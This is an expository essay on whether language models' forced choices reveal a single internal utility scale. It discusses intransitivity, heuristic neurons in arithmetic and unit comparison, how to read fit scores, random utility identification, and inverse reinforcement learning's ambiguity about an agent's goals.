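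If we apply the rule to all ten pairs, every gamble wins two of its four comparisons, and the best ordering predicts only seven of the ten choices. So a utility function does not always fit the choices that a local rule produces. But Tversky had spaced these gambles to expose the threshold. If neighbouring gambles differed by more than 0.1 in probability, the same rule would rank them all by probability, and a utility function would fit perfectly. Tversky thought that such shortcuts usually approximate people's true preferences well and fail mainly in situations designed to exploit them. Choices among outcomes that were not selected to test for a particular rule may therefore never reveal it.

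The evidence that people actually choose in cycles is disputed. Tversky selected eight students whose earlier choices suggested a threshold, and six of them later violated transitivity. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of such violations was still lacking.

### Where the equivalence stops

The rearrangement works only if the utility function splits into one score per attribute, and some utility functions don't. For example, the value of a heap of left and right shoes depends on how many pairs they make, so an extra left shoe adds value only if there is a spare right one. Comparing the number of left shoes in two heaps, and then the number of right shoes, would not determine which heap is better.

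Choices among three or more options are another limit. Piantadosi and Hayden note that going by a single attribute fails in some of these choices, and they leave open whether utility models for larger sets have a utility-free equivalent. A system could still work through a larger set two options at a time, keeping the winner of each comparison. Its choices between two gambles always match the products p·R, so the last gamble left would have the highest expected value. This limit does not support inferring a shared scale from forced choices, because those choices involve only two options.

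### Signals that look like value

Many studies had found brain activity that rises and falls with the value of an option. Piantadosi and Hayden's proof suggested that a different process might produce some of this activity. To test this, they simulated many choices between two gambles, with random probabilities and rewards between 0 and 1. For each choice they recorded the variable that decides the outcome under their method, which is the difference between the gambles on whichever attribute, probability or reward, has the larger relative difference. This variable correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value, although the simulated chooser never computes an expected value. A researcher who recorded such a signal across many trials could easily mistake it for a comparison of values.

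The correlation is with the difference in value between two options, so it doesn't explain a signal that tracks the value of one option shown alone. That signal has a simpler confound. In this simulation's random gambles, the probability of winning correlates at about 0.65 with the gamble's expected value, because it is one of the two factors multiplied to get that value. A signal that carried only the probability would therefore look like a rough measure of value. The problem is less serious if a signal tracks value across options that have no obvious attribute in common, and whether any signal does so became the main point of dispute.

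### Padoa-Schioppa's objections

The neuroscientist Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in his commentary *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, argued that the method applies to far fewer choices than Piantadosi and Hayden claimed. For example, someone might choose between quantities of apple juice and orange juice. Apple flavour is not larger or smaller than orange flavour in the way that one probability can be larger than another, so there is no relative difference to calculate. In his view, the only way to compare the flavours is to compute how much the chooser values each. Much of the evidence for value signals in the brain comes from choices between goods as different as these. He also went beyond correlational evidence by citing brain lesions that disrupt such choices.

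He also objected that if each lottery ticket has a price C, its value is p·R − C, which doesn't split into one score per attribute.

Piantadosi and Hayden answered in *Response* (2015) that the lottery tickets only need another rearrangement. In the notation used above, with c for half the difference in price, the first ticket is better when

d/P + e/M > c / (PM)

Suppose the safer gamble costs $10 and the riskier one costs $2. After costs they are worth $30 and $33, so the riskier one is now better. The left side of the formula is 0.064 and the right side is 4 / 39, or 0.103, so the condition fails and the riskier gamble is also better by the formula.

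The algebra is right, and this objection is wrong about what a rearrangement can do. But the $39 on the right-hand side is the expected value of an imaginary gamble with the average probability and the average reward, and the chooser needs it to judge whether a price difference of a few dollars is large or small. The method therefore still requires valuing a blend of the two tickets, even though it doesn't value either one separately. A brain or a network seems less likely to work this way than to compare two percentages.

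Piantadosi and Hayden replied that the chooser could look up a score for each juice flavour in a stored table and then treat flavour like any other attribute. They pointed out that Padoa-Schioppa's own model of juice choices gives each juice such a score. They conceded that their argument does not apply to choices made without first scoring each attribute.

This objection still partly holds. A flavour score that guides choices has to reflect how much the chooser likes the flavour, so it is already a value, though for the flavour and not the whole option. The reply works because the juices also differ in quantity, so an option's value would have to combine its flavour score with its quantity. If the quantities were equal, comparing flavour scores would be the same as comparing the values of the options.

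The same problem is more acute when comparing a kayak with a carbon tax. A kayak has a resale price and a carbon tax affects emissions, but each can barely be scored on the other's attribute. A network could compare them vertically if it scored both on broad attributes such as benefit to the user, benefit to other people and risk of harm. The fewer and broader these attributes are, the closer the network comes to having a shared scale, and it would have one if the only attribute were overall desirability.

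### A common scale for attributes

Adding differences across several attributes requires a common unit. A system can't add a difference in user benefit to a difference in risk of harm unless it has some way to settle how much of one offsets how much of the other. Piantadosi and Hayden accept something like this. Their method puts relative differences on a common scale, but they describe it as an abstract scale for comparing attributes, which doesn't assign a value to either option.

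A network that chooses by adding up the differences between two options' attributes does not use a single internal value scale, because the sum belongs to the pair rather than to either option. This distinction would matter less if the network scored every option on the same attributes and always gave them the same weights, since its trade-offs would then be consistent everywhere. An exchange rate calculated from the fitted utilities would describe a real feature of the network, the ratio between two weights. An intervention might not reveal much difference either. If an experimenter raised a kayak's score for benefit to the user, the network would choose the kayak more often over both coffee mugs and tax laws, as would a network with a shared scale.

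The system that puts lives before money has no weights that an exchange rate could reflect. Raising the money rule's score for $1,000 could rank that sum above $100,000 but never above a life. Neither system has a shared scale, but assuming one would cause few wrong predictions about the vertical system and could cause serious ones about the priority system. The choices that distinguish the two systems may be rare in the data, as the single exception among the six outcomes was.

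Every language model also gives each option a score, in a sense. Its last step assigns a number to every possible next piece of text, and in a forced choice the letter with the higher number is the more likely answer. These scores are not enough to establish a shared scale. The network could compare the options by any rule and then raise the number for the winning letter, so the numbers would reflect a comparison it had already made.

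### Narrow rules in trained networks

Studies of arithmetic and measurement suggest that trained networks sometimes use a mixture of rules. These tasks have correct answers and don't involve preferences, so the findings show that a mixture of rules is a possible mechanism for value choices but don't establish that networks use it to make them.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of individual neurons with those from other problems and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

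Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is highly active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or the size of one of the numbers in the problem. The problem 226 − 68 fits several patterns, and the small increases from the matching neurons add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

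They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. One would expect a partial loss if each answer depends on several rules. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, they removed 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match a particular problem, and accuracy dropped almost to zero.

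This is fairly strong evidence, because it comes from interventions as well as correlations. But Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of pattern themselves, and they warn that people may impose their own categories on a network. They also warn that the results might differ for models that read numbers one digit at a time. Other researchers have proposed different accounts of arithmetic in language models, including geometric representations of numbers and separate pathways for rough and exact calculation. Training can also produce a single algorithm, as it has in small networks trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

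A bag of heuristics can also give consistent answers when a question is asked in different ways. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems. A core set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in another format but not as an equation, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. These neurons help write the answer, so the copying may have partly transferred the answer itself. Even so, the overlap suggests that a network can respond consistently to different wordings because the same narrow rules apply to all of them, so such consistency is weak evidence for a single underlying quantity.

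The closest parallel to value choices comes from comparing measurements. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. This task has a shared scale, because both lengths can be converted to metres. But a network could also rely on two local cues that conflict in this example: which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit.

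The language models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other and badly when the two were close. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear models to how strongly each language model preferred one answer over the other. The table gives the share of variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that the linear models explained in new comparisons of metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter one.

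| Information in the linear model | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the lengths | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The true difference explains 69% of the variation across all comparisons, but the close comparisons suggest that the network was relying on separate cues, not converting units with occasional random slips. In those comparisons, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit together explain 76% of the variation. Those two facts would not help to predict random slips. A utility model would probably have fitted better than the common scale in the table, because it could give each length whatever number fitted best instead of the correct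 one. The network's use of separate cues would then have been even harder to detect from the overall fit.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They looked for parts that track the differences in number and in unit, replaced them with the same parts from other comparisons, and checked whether the answer changed as the two cues predicted. This worked more often than replacing parts that track the two lengths on a common scale. Replacing the common-scale parts still worked more often than chance, so the networks may also represent the converted lengths to some extent.

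## How strong a test is a high fit score?

A high fit score is evidence against any process that would probably have scored lower, such as flipping a coin for every answer. But some systems that choose by local rules would score as well as a network with a shared scale.

### The odds against coin flips

Suppose a chooser flips a fair coin once for each pair of n options. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs with two possible answers each, so the number of equally likely sets of answers is 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2. A set contains no cycle exactly when it matches one of the n! ways to rank the options. The chance that the coin-flipper's choices are transitive is therefore

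n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

| Options | Pairs | Chance that coin flips are transitive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about one in ten million |
| 500 | 124,750 | about one in 10^36,419 |

Transitive choices are almost useless as evidence when there are only three options, but with ten options they are enough to rule out random choice.

A good held-out score also excludes some other possibilities. A network might give an arbitrary answer to each question and repeat it every time. Its answers would be perfectly confident, but numbers fitted to 7% of the pairs would predict the rest no better than chance. GPT-4o's score of 92.0% rules this out. It also rules out a network that always answers "A", because pooling the two orders would turn all its choices into ties and leave nothing to predict.

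### Local rules that would pass

Suppose a system sorts the 500 outcomes into ten domains of 50 and ranks the outcomes within each domain separately. When it compares outcomes from two different domains, it decides by domain alone, so it prefers every outcome in one to every outcome in the other. The domains follow a consistent order, except that gifts beat jobs, jobs beat policies, and policies beat gifts.

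Every triple of a gift, a job and a policy is then a cycle. There are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 of these cycles, but they make up only 0.6% of all triples. The best single ranking gets one of the three kinds of comparison wrong, which is 2,500 pairs or 2.0% of the total, and predicts the other 98.0% correctly.

This system gives no outcome an overall value, and its preferences between whole domains form a cycle. It would still beat GPT-4o's held-out accuracy, and its rate of preference cycles would be under 1%, matching what Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest networks. In a random test of 1,000 pairs, about 20 would come from the pair of domains that the ranking gets backwards, and a researcher who saw only the average would probably attribute those errors to noise. Reporting accuracy separately for each pair of domains would expose the problem, because accuracy for that pair would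 be 0%.

### A utility index that exists by construction

The scores that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If u is a token's logit and τ is a setting called temperature, the probability of answering "A" is

P(A) = exp(u_A / τ) / Σ exp(u_j / τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to analyse choices. In that model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock from a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), and the chooser takes the highest total. So whenever a network answers with a single token, its logits serve as a utility index for that menu.

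The identity holds for every network and every prompt, including prompts about which the network has no preference. If a network answers "A" 69% of the time and "B" 31% of the time at a temperature of 1, the gap between the logits is 0.8. Different percentages would give a different gap. The ranking of tokens within one prompt also can't contain a cycle, because each token has one logit. Buchanan and Foster stress that the empirical question is whether the logits stay stable from one menu to another.

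They tested this in June 2026 on twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven open-weight models. Each question listed portfolios with their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with one letter. The table shows four of their six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| What a stable index requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
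| Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Choose transitively | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Split evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The transitivity scores are high, but the earlier baseline does not apply to them. Buchanan and Foster count only triples in which the first two choices imply an answer to the third, so choosing at random would give a score of 0.5.

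The scores in the last row correspond to large changes in the odds for some models. If every pair scored 0.122, the odds would change by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 4-to-1 preference into roughly 60 to 1 or 1 to 4. However, the test tends to give lower scores to models with strong preferences, because it measures the absolute change in the logit gap. Gemma 4 31B has the largest gaps of the seven open-weight models and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk attitude, the copy with a target scale four times as large scored 0.496 and the one with the smallest scale scored 0.948. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model is more coherent.

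Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's preferences are fairly stable in order but not in strength. A network could still have a shared scale whose values depend on the rest of the prompt. But exchange rates rely on the distances between fitted numbers, and adding a third option that nobody should choose can change those distances.

### One formula for 170 portfolios

Buchanan and Foster also fitted a specific utility function. For a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, it is

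V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where β measures aversion to risk. For example, one portfolio might return 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. By the formula, Gemma 4 31B (β = 0.0045) should choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.0114) the safer one. Every model came out averse to risk.

For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation (R²) in the logit gaps. This is a harder test than fitting 500 outcomes with a free mean and variance for each, because the formula has to fit all 170 portfolios with just two parameters, β and an overall scale. But a good fit doesn't establish how the network chooses. The formula predicts a gap proportional to the difference in μ minus β times the difference in μ² + σ². A network could produce that gap by comparing the two portfolios on each attribute and adding the differences,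 as in Tversky's vertical processing, without computing an overall value for either one.

Different utility functions can also produce the same score. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same options in a more compact format, R² for Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0.886, but β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which makes the model almost indifferent to risk.

### What can raise a score

Most pairs in a long ranking are far apart. In a ranking of 500 outcomes, 81% of pairs are more than 50 places apart. A chooser that followed the ranking for those pairs and flipped a coin for the rest would score 90.5%, close to GPT-4o's 92.0%. A score at that level is therefore compatible with having no order among near neighbours. Exchange rates depend on comparisons between near neighbours, because they estimate the point where the network is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues also used an adaptive procedure that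 concentrates the fitting on close pairs, while the test pairs are random and so mostly easier.

Buchanan and Foster show how much the choice of pairs can affect a fit score. Their main analysis used pairs that differ widely in return and risk, which give the most precise estimates of the formula's parameters. When they drew pairs at random from the same grid, R² for the open-weight models fell from 0.89–0.98 to 0.48–0.71. The models, prompt and formula were the same, and the estimates of β changed by at most 12%.

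Held-out pairs are also new only as combinations, because the ranking already places both outcomes based on other comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues fitted 8,965 pairs, so each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons on average. Held-out pairs therefore test whether the ranking is consistent, but not whether anyone could predict the network's choices about an outcome missing from the list.

Forced answers make a network look more decisive than it may be. A network must answer "A" or "B" even if it can't compare the two outcomes, so gaps in its preferences don't appear in the data. When the two portfolios were identical, and there was nothing to prefer, nine of the twelve networks scored below 0.1, which means they gave the same letter nearly every time. High confidence in a forced choice is therefore weak evidence of a preference.

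Averaging over the two orders removes most of this letter bias before fitting. To see how often position decides a choice, Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models each pair in both orders and counted the pairs in which a model picked the same position twice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs whose fitted utilities were equal. A user who asks once gets only one order, so a report of the fit should also give its accuracy for each order.

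The noise terms in a Thurstonian model can make rule-following look like indecision. Suppose a network picks a kayak over a policy in all twenty answers, and picks a coffee mug over the kayak in all twenty. If the policy has a fitted mean of 1 and the mug a mean of −1, no mean for the kayak fits both results. Giving the kayak a mean near 0 and a very large standard deviation can improve the fit, because the model then predicts about 50% in each case. The network then appears undecided about the kayak, although two simple rules would predict all forty answers. Held-out accuracy uses only the means, so it would still count at least one of these pairs as an error. Real indecision should produce nearly even splits, so researchers could check for hidden rules by reporting how lopsided the network's answers were in the pairs that the model got wrong.

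A utility model can fit any set of choices if it allows enough noise. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) measures the smallest disturbance to a person's utilities, beliefs or prices that would make their choices consistent with expected utility. In three experiments with over 1,000 participants each, people whose choices were almost perfectly consistent with some utility function varied widely in how close they came to expected utility. A good fit to a utility function can therefore reflect quite different degrees of consistency, depending on which functions and how much noise the researcher allows.

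To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each good, such as lives saved in a given country, that relates the utilities to the logarithm of the quantity. They leave out goods for which the curve fits badly. This further selection is part of the reason the curves fit the remaining goods closely.

### Comparisons that a fit should report

A researcher who wants to show more than an ordering has to compare the single-scale model with models that have no shared scale, testing them all on the same held-out pairs.

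One rival model gives each domain its own scale and adds a table of which domain takes priority over which. In the example with ten domains, this model would predict every choice, against 98.0% for the best single ranking. The single-scale model can make a stronger prediction than this rival. If researchers fit each domain separately, each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. If the domains truly share a scale, researchers could convert each of the other nine scales into the first by adjusting its zero and unit. Those 18 adjustments should then be enough to predict all 112,500 choices between domains. Success would be hard to explain if the domains had unrelated scales.

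Another rival model scores each outcome on several attributes and gives large differences disproportionate weight. If differences counted only in proportion to their size, the model would make the same choices as a single scale, and comparing fit scores could not separate them. A third kind of rival uses context to select a rule. For example, it might apply different weights if either text mentions a death. Pairs that trigger the special rule are the most informative tests of this model, but they may be rare in a random sample. Sasaki and colleagues' study of length comparisons shows the value of testing rivals where they disagree, since the true difference in length predicted well overall but failed almost completely in close comparisons.

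A fit score should also be compared with the highest score that the consistency of the answers allows. Researchers could estimate that maximum by asking every held-out question another twenty times and measuring how often the majority answer stays the same. A score of 92.0% would leave almost nothing to explain if the majority answer stayed the same in 93% of pairs. But if it stayed the same in 99%, the single-scale model would be missing a consistent pattern in about 7% of pairs, or nearly 9,000 of the 124,750.

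Finally, the method needs testing on networks whose preferences are known. Buchanan and Foster did half of this by training Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with a chosen β. With a target of 0.0001, they recovered 0.000087 on new menus, and with a target of 0.0045, they recovered 0.00456. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors put both outside. The misses are small, so the experiment still shows that the method can recover a utility function when a network's choices follow one.

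Buchanan and Foster's first attempt at this training targeted only the formula, with a correction for position bias. The nearly risk-neutral model reached an R² of 0.9997 but scored 0.355 on the test that adds a worse third portfolio. They then added penalties for this and other kinds of instability, which raised the score to 0.948. The final models are therefore stable partly because they were trained to be, and the earlier model fit the formula almost perfectly without that stability.

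A complete test would also involve training a network on local rules, such as the circular precedence among domains, and checking whether the fitting procedure detects them. Buchanan and Foster report no such experiment. They also limit their claims to single-token answers about portfolios, and leave open whether the preferences persist when a model reasons at length or chooses in other domains. In a small check with four models, reasoning before the answer lowered β in two and raised it in the other two.

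### The argument from compression

The best argument from choices alone for a shared scale is that it is simpler than a separate answer for every pair. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but 500 values are enough to settle them all. Training can't have covered these pairs individually, yet the larger networks answer them consistently. A network that works out a value for each outcome can reuse it in every comparison, so adding an outcome requires one more value instead of 500 more answers. On this view, more capable networks fit better because they have learned this simpler method.

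Storing an arbitrary answer for every pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits. Storing a ranking of those outcomes takes log₂(500!), or about 3,767 bits, which is 33 times less.

But local rules compress too. In the system with ten domains, a ranking of 50 outcomes takes about 214 bits, so ten of them take 2,142. Recording which domain wins in each of the 45 pairs of domains adds 45 bits, for a total of 2,187, well below the 3,767 bits for a single ranking of all 500 outcomes. This assumes that the system can tell from a description whether an outcome is a gift or a policy, which a language model needs to do for many other purposes. If it also had to store each outcome's domain, the total would be about 3,800 bits, almost the same as for the single ranking. Simplicity therefore doesn't favour a shared scale over local rules, even if training tends to produce simple systems.

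Networks compute their answers from the text rather than storing a list, so they can choose between outcomes that nobody has asked them about before. This doesn't show that they use a shared scale, because a local rule for gifts would also cover a bicycle that was never on the list. The fitted utility model has no number for the bicycle until someone compares it with other outcomes. About nine comparisons would locate it, each halving the range of possible positions in the ranking, and the other 491 choices could then test the prediction. A network with orderly local rules would also pass this test.

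Outcomes that belong to two domains at once would provide a stronger test. One could offer a network a kayak together with a carbon tax. If the network valued the combination on a shared scale, all its choices about it should fit one position in the ranking. If it used separate rules, it might apply the gift rule when the alternative was a coffee mug and the policy rule when the alternative was a tax cut, and no single position would then fit. The gambles that Mazeika and colleagues tested come closest to this, because a gamble combines several outcomes and expected utility predicts the gamble's value from the values of those outcomes. The prediction improves as networks become more capable, which would be hard to explain with a crude order of precedence. But scoring every outcome on the same few attributes, with fixed weights, could explain the improvement just as well as a shared scale.

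## What can unlimited choice data still not identify?

Asking more questions removes some uncertainty about a network's choices. If a network picks a kayak over a coffee mug in 14 of 20 answers, its underlying rate of choosing the kayak could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. After 20,000 answers, a researcher would know that rate to within about one percentage point.

Some uncertainty remains even when every choice percentage is known exactly, because different systems can produce the same percentages. A hypothesis is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from its rivals. If two systems produce the same percentages on one set of questions, more answers to those questions can't distinguish them, but a different question might.

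### Two rankings that look like indifference

Suppose a network compares three policies: a tax rise (A), no change (B) and a tax cut (C). In half its conversations it ranks them A, B, C, and in the other half C, B, A, perhaps because it sometimes answers like a left-wing commentator and sometimes like a right-wing one. Each policy therefore beats each of the others half the time. A Thurstonian model fits these results perfectly by giving all three policies the same mean, so the network appears indifferent even though it has a firm preference in every conversation.

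Offering all three policies at once separates the two cases.

| Options offered | Two opposite rankings | One scale with equal means and equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | 50% each | 50% each |
| All three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each |

Giving each policy its own standard deviation would not make the single-scale model fit. If the means are equal and the draws are independent, B's share of the three-way choice can't fall below 25%. Even if B's value never varies, B wins whenever A and C both draw lower values, which happens a quarter of the time. The model could match B's 0% share only if A's draw were high whenever C's was low, and that would only restate the two rankings.

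Mazeika and colleagues fitted their model to pairs, so their data can't separate these cases. GPT-4o's high average confidence (90.3%, against 58.7% for coin flips) limits how common such mixtures could be, though. If GPT-4o used two rankings equally often and was otherwise perfectly consistent, the rankings could disagree on about 23% of pairs. Those pairs would look like close calls, which exchange rates depend on.

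A mixture of rankings could come from a shared scale whose values change between conversations. Even then, an exchange rate calculated from the pooled answers might not describe the network in any single conversation.

### Four options and every possible menu

In economics, a *random utility model* draws a ranking at random for each choice and picks the highest-ranked option available. With three options, choices from every menu are enough to calculate how often the model uses each ranking. For example, it picks B over A whenever B ranks higher, but picks B from all three only when B ranks first. Subtracting the percentage of times it picks B from all three from the percentage of times it picks B over A gives how often it uses the ranking C, B, A. In the tax example, that is 50% − 0% = 50%.

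With four or more options, choice data generally cannot identify the share of each ranking, as Turansick (2021) explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. There are more unknown shares than independent percentages in the data. Three options have six rankings, whose shares add up to 100%, so five shares are unknown. The menus supply five independent percentages, one from each pair and two from the three-way choice. Four options have 24 rankings and 23 unknown shares, but the menus supply only 17 independent percentages. Ten options have over 3.6 million rankings, and the menus supply 4,097 independent percentages.

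The economists Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik recognised the problem in 1986, and Peter Fishburn published a simple example in 1998. His example compares two systems, each of which uses two rankings equally often. Here, the rankings cover the discovery of a new species, a carbon tax, a kayak and a coffee mug.

| System | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linked one way | species, tax, kayak, mug | tax, species, mug, kayak |
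| Linked the other way | species, tax, mug, kayak | tax, species, kayak, mug |

The two systems have no ranking in common, yet they give the same percentages on every menu. The four options make 11 menus of two or more. If a menu includes the species or the tax, neither system picks a gift. If it includes both, the systems pick each one half the time. When only the gifts are available, they pick the kayak half the time and the mug half the time.

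A third system could flip one coin to order the species and the tax, and another to order the gifts. It would use all four rankings equally often and still give the same percentages. The difference matters for local rules because one hidden setting controls preferences in both domains in the first two systems, while each domain has its own setting in the third. Turansick describes the general problem, which is that choices show how often each preference holds, but not necessarily how often two preferences hold together.

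Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 exactly what complete menu data determine. For any option and any set of others, they fix how often that set, and nothing else, ranks above the option. In all three systems in the example, the species and the tax are the only options above the kayak half the time. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) showed that all the remaining ambiguity comes from one kind of swap. It involves two rankings that have the same options in their upper parts but order both the upper and lower parts differently, and it exchanges their lower parts. A finite series of such swaps, each applied to some share of the choices, connects any two mixtures that give identical percentages.

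One way to recover a unique mixture is to restrict which rankings the system may use. For example, if every preference it draws obeys expected utility, choices among lotteries determine the mixture. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) found that the mixture is generally not unique for broader classes of preferences, although for one class it is unique if every preference favours lotteries with better prospects. These restrictions have to be severe, since Chambers and Turansick (2024) proved that the fraction of all rankings that an identifiable model can allow falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

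Identification is easier if the only alternatives to a single scale are mixtures of a few noisy scales. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) studied mixtures in which each component assigns every option a value and ranks the options with a particular kind of noise. A mixture of two such scales is identifiable with four or more options. With n options, the guarantee fails once there are at least (n + 1)/2 scales, which means 251 scales for 500 options. But these models describe rankings of a whole list, and forced choices between pairs contain less information.

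Another way is to collect data that link one choice to another. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a recent proof that one such kind, random binary choice paths, identifies the mixture. One could ask a language model about the species and the tax, and then about the kayak and the mug, in the same conversation. Choosing the species would always go with choosing the kayak in the first linked system, and with choosing the mug in the second. With separate coins, the two answers would be unrelated. But the test assumes that the ranking lasts for the whole conversation and that the first answer doesn't influence the second.

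### Strong preferences and low noise

A network that picks the kayak 73% of the time may have a strong preference and choose erratically, or have a weak preference and choose carefully. The softmax function, applied to the values of two options, makes this explicit:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Vx − Vy)))

Vx and Vy are the two values, and the precision β is the inverse of the temperature, so less noise means higher precision. A value gap of 2 with a precision of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-valued option, and so does a gap of 0.5 with a precision of 2. Only the product of gap and precision affects the choice, so multiplying every value by some number and dividing the precision by the same number changes nothing. Likewise, doubling every mean and standard deviation in the Thurstonian model leaves all its predictions unchanged.

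GPT-4o's higher confidence doesn't show that it has stronger preferences than a smaller network, because it may have the same preferences and less noise. Exchange rates within one network don't have this problem, because multiplying all the values by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged.

The estimated ratios between utility gaps may be wrong if noise varies with the kind of comparison. Suppose a network has a precision of 2 when comparing gifts and 0.5 when comparing policies, whose descriptions are harder to interpret. It would choose the higher-utility option 73% of the time both for two gifts with a gap of 0.5 and for two policies with a gap of 2. A researcher who assumed equal noise would conclude that the gaps are equal, although one is four times the other. The Thurstonian model only partly allows for this, because it assigns a noise level to each outcome rather than to each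 kind of comparison.

With an open-weight language model, researchers can set the sampling temperature and read the logits directly, which removes the randomness of individual answers. They still can't infer the size of an internal value difference from the output. A logit gap of 0.8 might come from an internal difference of 0.8, or from a difference of 0.4 that a later layer doubles.

### Goals and the planning that serves them

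Noise of this kind makes choices less predictable, but people are still more likely to choose the better option. Systematic errors can mislead an observer more. Someone who wants to save money but never thinks beyond the current week will often spend it, and an observer who assumes they plan well will conclude that they don't care about saving.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised in an early paper on the method, published in 2000, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so any behaviour is optimal.

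*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) distinguishes several sources of this ambiguity. One is the choice of zero and unit, which is as harmless here as it is for utilities. Another is a lack of variety in the situations observed. For example, a network that prefers Bob to work hard may value hard work, or it may value the promotion that hard work usually brings. Telling the network that Bob's effort doesn't affect his chances of promotion could separate the two. If an agent plans perfectly, observing it in environments that cover every way actions could lead to outcomes would remove this source of ambiguity.

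Even with unlimited choice data, a reward function may have a structure that behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose one robot gets 10 points for reaching the kitchen and loses a point for every step. Another has the same rewards, but also gains 2 points whenever it moves a room closer and loses 2 whenever it moves a room further away. From three rooms away, every route to the kitchen earns 6 extra points, because any points lost by moving away are regained on the way back. So the best route is the same for both robots, although only the second gets a reward for progress along the way.

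Armstrong and Mindermann's own concern is with agents that may not plan well. They write an agent's behaviour as

policy = planner(reward)

The policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner is whatever turns the reward into that policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer is assumed to know the policy perfectly already, so further observation can't help.

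They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: let the planner produce the policy whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function at all. They also describe three simple ways to account for any policy:

- *A reward fitted to the policy*: each action the agent takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
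- *A planner that ignores reward*: every action has a reward of 0, and the planner contains the whole policy.
- *A reversed planner and reward*: each action the agent takes has a reward of −1 and every other action has 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A network that picks a kayak over a mug might value giving the answer "kayak" to that question, might be a lookup table with no values, or might consistently pick whatever it values least. All three explanations predict its answers perfectly, so even unlimited choice data cannot distinguish them.

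The choice between these accounts matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred reward for something other than predicting the same behaviour. An assistant trying to help someone get what they want would act quite differently depending on which account it used. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

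### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest account gives little reason to reject any of the three accounts above, even the one whose planner deliberately picks the worst option, which seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. A program for the true pair can already compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three accounts, so none of them needs a much longer program than the true pair.

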